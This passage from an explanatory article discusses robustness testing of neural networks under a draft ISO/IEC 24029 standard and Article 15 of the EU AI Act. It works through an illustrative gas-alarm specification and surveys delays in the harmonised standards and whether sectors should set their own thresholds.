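Part 3 covers statistical methods, which explore more of the domain but prove nothing about the untested inputs in between. The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft describes five kinds of measure.

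| Measure | What testers estimate | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of performance on altered or unfamiliar data | Loss is below a threshold |
| Targeted tests | Share of tests that fail after a specified change | Failure rate is below a threshold |
| Separability | Smallest perturbation that changes the answer | Comparison between networks only |
| Reliability engineering | Probability that the network violates a robustness property | Probability is below a critical level |
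| Curvature | How complicated the shape formed by the outputs is | Comparison between networks only |

Developers must specify their robustness objectives and measures at the start of a project. They must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing, based on the task, domain, use and existing good practice. If the network doesn't keep learning once it is in use, they must regularly test it on new data against the same thresholds, and more often when the risk is higher.

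The draft gives no numbers for its thresholds. A single number for every use would make little sense. A failure rate of 1% might be acceptable in software that sorts holiday photos, but in the earlier braking example, a 1% chance of a false report at each check triggered the brakes about 720 times an hour.

A weakness of the rule on timing, however, is that a developer who sets no threshold at the start can set one during development, after measuring the network's baseline performance. If accuracy fell by 8 percentage points under noise, for example, the developer could choose a limit of 10. The developer would have to justify this choice in writing, but the draft doesn't specify who has to accept the justification.

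A constant function would do well on all five measures. Its outputs form a single point, the simplest possible shape, which scores well on the curvature measure. The draft also treats low uncertainty as a sign of robustness, so a network that always answered "no alarm" with complete confidence would look excellent. Only a targeted test can require the output to change, and a constant function passes the draft's one example, which adds a positive phrase to a text.

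The draft does describe test data that could fill this gap, consisting of pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature under test. If that feature changes the correct answer, the developer can require a different output for each input. The draft leaves this choice to the developer.

Part 3 is not known to have been published. The ballot on the draft ran until 27 April 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

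### A specification for a gas alarm

An imagined alarm network shows what a developer has to add to these rules. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The network monitors a boiler room for methane leaks. It reads eight gas sensors, a thermometer and a humidity sensor, and can sound an alarm and close the gas supply. The gas sensors measure methane as a percentage of its lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration at which it can burn in air. Steam falsely raises their readings, so the network has to distinguish steam from methane.

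The domain covers temperatures from 5 to 45 °C, relative humidity from 10% to 95%, and methane from 0 to 100% of the explosive limit, and it requires at least seven working gas sensors. Outside this domain, the system must report a fault to an operator. The draft of Part 3 accepts handing over to an operator as a way to achieve robustness, but testers must then check that the system detects when to do so.

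The network's output is either "alarm" or "no alarm", and the specification sets a pass rate for each kind of change.

| Change | Required response | Minimum pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steam raises up to three readings by up to 10 percentage points for up to 30 seconds, while actual methane stays below 2% | No alarm | 99.9% |
| A leak raises methane at any sensor from below 2% to at least 10% and keeps it there | Alarm within 60 seconds | 99.5% |
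| The same leak occurs during a release of steam | Alarm within 60 seconds | 99.5% |

The pass rate for steam depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. The boiler releases steam about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If one release in a thousand sets off the alarm, the boiler shuts down needlessly about four times a year. The staff have warned that if it shut down more often than this, someone would eventually disconnect the alarm.

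For leaks, the engineers start from the risk of an explosion. They expect one leak every ten years. If the network misses it, a separate mechanical valve stops the gas in nine cases out of ten, and gas that gets past the valve ignites in one case out of five. If the network misses a share q of leaks, the expected number of explosions per year is

0.1 × q × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002q.

The site's owner and the safety regulator accept at most one explosion in 100,000 years, so q can't exceed 0.5%.

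The time limit comes from the fastest leak the engineers consider realistic. In that leak, methane takes five minutes to rise from 10% of the explosive limit to 50%, the highest level they allow. Closing the supply and bringing the fans to full speed takes four minutes, which leaves one minute for the network.

The stricter pass rate applies to the less dangerous mistake because the boiler releases steam 36,500 times as often as it leaks gas. A developer who set both rates based only on the severity of each mistake would probably produce a network that raises too many false alarms.

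The specification accepts either answer between 2% and 10% methane, so the network can switch from "no alarm" to "alarm" anywhere in that range.

The combination of leak and steam needs its own test because a network could pass the other two tests by ignoring its gas sensors whenever the air is humid. The draft of Part 3 requires testers to evaluate meaningful combinations of perturbations. The engineers keep the rate at 99.5% because a damaged boiler could release gas and steam at once. If leaks and steam were unrelated, missing every leak during a steam release would add little to the overall risk, since steam is present only about 0.35% of the time.

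If the network misses none of 598 random leak tests, the binomial test described earlier shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.5% of leaks. Steam requires 2,995 tests without a false alarm. A good overall rate doesn't rule out dangerous failures in one part of the domain. If leaks in one corner of the room made up only 0.4% of the tests, the network could miss all of them and still pass 99.6% of the tests. The draft requires testers to check each part of the domain against its own threshold. Testing leaks separately at all eight sensors would take 4,784 tests.

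No constant function can pass both the steam tests and the leak tests. The specification's numbers come from people who know the boiler, the staff and the acceptable risk. A general standard can't contain these numbers, but it can require developers to find them.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, applies its main safety requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A provider, the company that develops a system or places it on the market under its own name, can use backup systems to help achieve this.

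The Act contains no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness. Under Article 9, providers must test a system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that suit its purpose. They choose these thresholds themselves before testing, as in the ISO/IEC draft. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness for which providers tested the system. For some products, an independent body also examines the evidence.

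Article 15 doesn't explicitly require a system to respond to meaningful changes. The accuracy requirement covers this indirectly, since a detector that misses tumours gives wrong answers. How much protection it offers depends on the measure the provider chooses. For example, a detector that always returns "no nodule" can have high accuracy but a detection rate of zero.

The article's section on cybersecurity comes closer by requiring providers, where appropriate, to take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. Invariance attacks fit this description, but the usual adversarial tests don't include them, so a provider could easily run those tests and miss excessive invariance.

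### New dates and a missing standard

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, according to a 2024 brief by the JRC, the European Commission's research service. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council postponed them, acknowledging that late standards had made compliance harder than expected. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

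The Act relies on harmonised standards, written by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, to turn general duties into technical requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 24029 doesn't by itself give a company this presumption.

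Robustness was supposed to be part of draft standard prEN 18229-2. In February 2026, ETUC still described the draft as covering accuracy and robustness, and reported that the working group was about to send it to the Commission. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the same number under the title "Transparency". Accuracy has moved to Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. Robustness is now Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body. DIN's entry for Part 2 has the old title but a summary about transparency, so anyone who orders that draft to read about robustness may get the wrong document.

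The robustness project therefore began only 16 months before the first of the new dates. Normally, a draft goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national standards bodies. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they would shorten this procedure by skipping the vote on AI standards whose enquiry had a positive result. Any comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version.

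The draft standard on quality management for the AI Act drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, ETUC reports. Luxembourg's list nevertheless included it among the published standards by July. If Part 5 moved as quickly after its own enquiry, it could still appear before December 2027, but the draft still has to be finished, and the Commission's review would add more time.

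### Should general standards or sectors set the thresholds?

According to StandICT.eu's summary, Part 4 is meant for all sectors, and the original plan for accuracy and robustness was equally general. Critics object that robustness depends on which part of the performance should stay stable, which perturbations the system will meet and where people will use it, so it isn't a fixed property of the system. The type of data and the design of the model also affect which tests are suitable. In its request for standards, the Commission recognised that providers need a range of technical options that fit a system's purpose, but the planned standards don't yet offer this much detail, so a provider can read a general standard and still not know which test to run.

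One answer is for a general standard to fix the vocabulary and the procedure, such as defining the domain, setting thresholds before testing and keeping records. Each sector then identifies its own perturbations and chooses its own thresholds. The gas alarm fits this approach, since its specification took its form from the general rules and its numbers from the hazard analysis. Its 0.1% failure rate for steam would be too high for a braking system that checks for obstacles 20 times a second, because it would allow 72 false reports an hour.

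However, this works only if the sector sets thresholds. If it doesn't, two manufacturers of the same gas alarm could choose pass rates of 99.5% and 95% for leaks while both following the general procedure. With the other numbers unchanged, the second alarm would allow ten times as many explosions, and a buyer would have to study the hazard analysis to notice. A common minimum prevents this, although it can be too narrow, like the false-activation tests in the US braking standard.

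EU law is giving sectors a larger role. Under the amending regulation, the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties for a product if that product's own law already gives equal or better protection. The European Parliament and Council also want the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those for particular products. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but their own laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to its Articles 8 to 15.

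The regulation also removed machinery from the products directly covered by the Act's high-risk rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* criticises this because AI increasingly performs safety functions in machines, and its failure can kill or injure workers. Whether protection falls will depend on what the machinery rules require instead. Article 15 sets no thresholds, so strict sector thresholds could protect workers better, but a sector rule that only repeats Article 15's word "appropriate" would add no protection.

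A sector can also be too broad for a single threshold. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which space agencies and companies agree on common standards, published a handbook on machine learning in 2024. Its handbooks give guidance rather than binding requirements, so each mission still has to set its own limits. Operators may lose a picture if a network that sorts satellite photographs makes a mistake, but they may lose the spacecraft if the network steers a lander by the craters below it. Radiation can disturb the cameras in both cases, so the same tests may suit both networks, but the lander's network needs a much lower failure rate.
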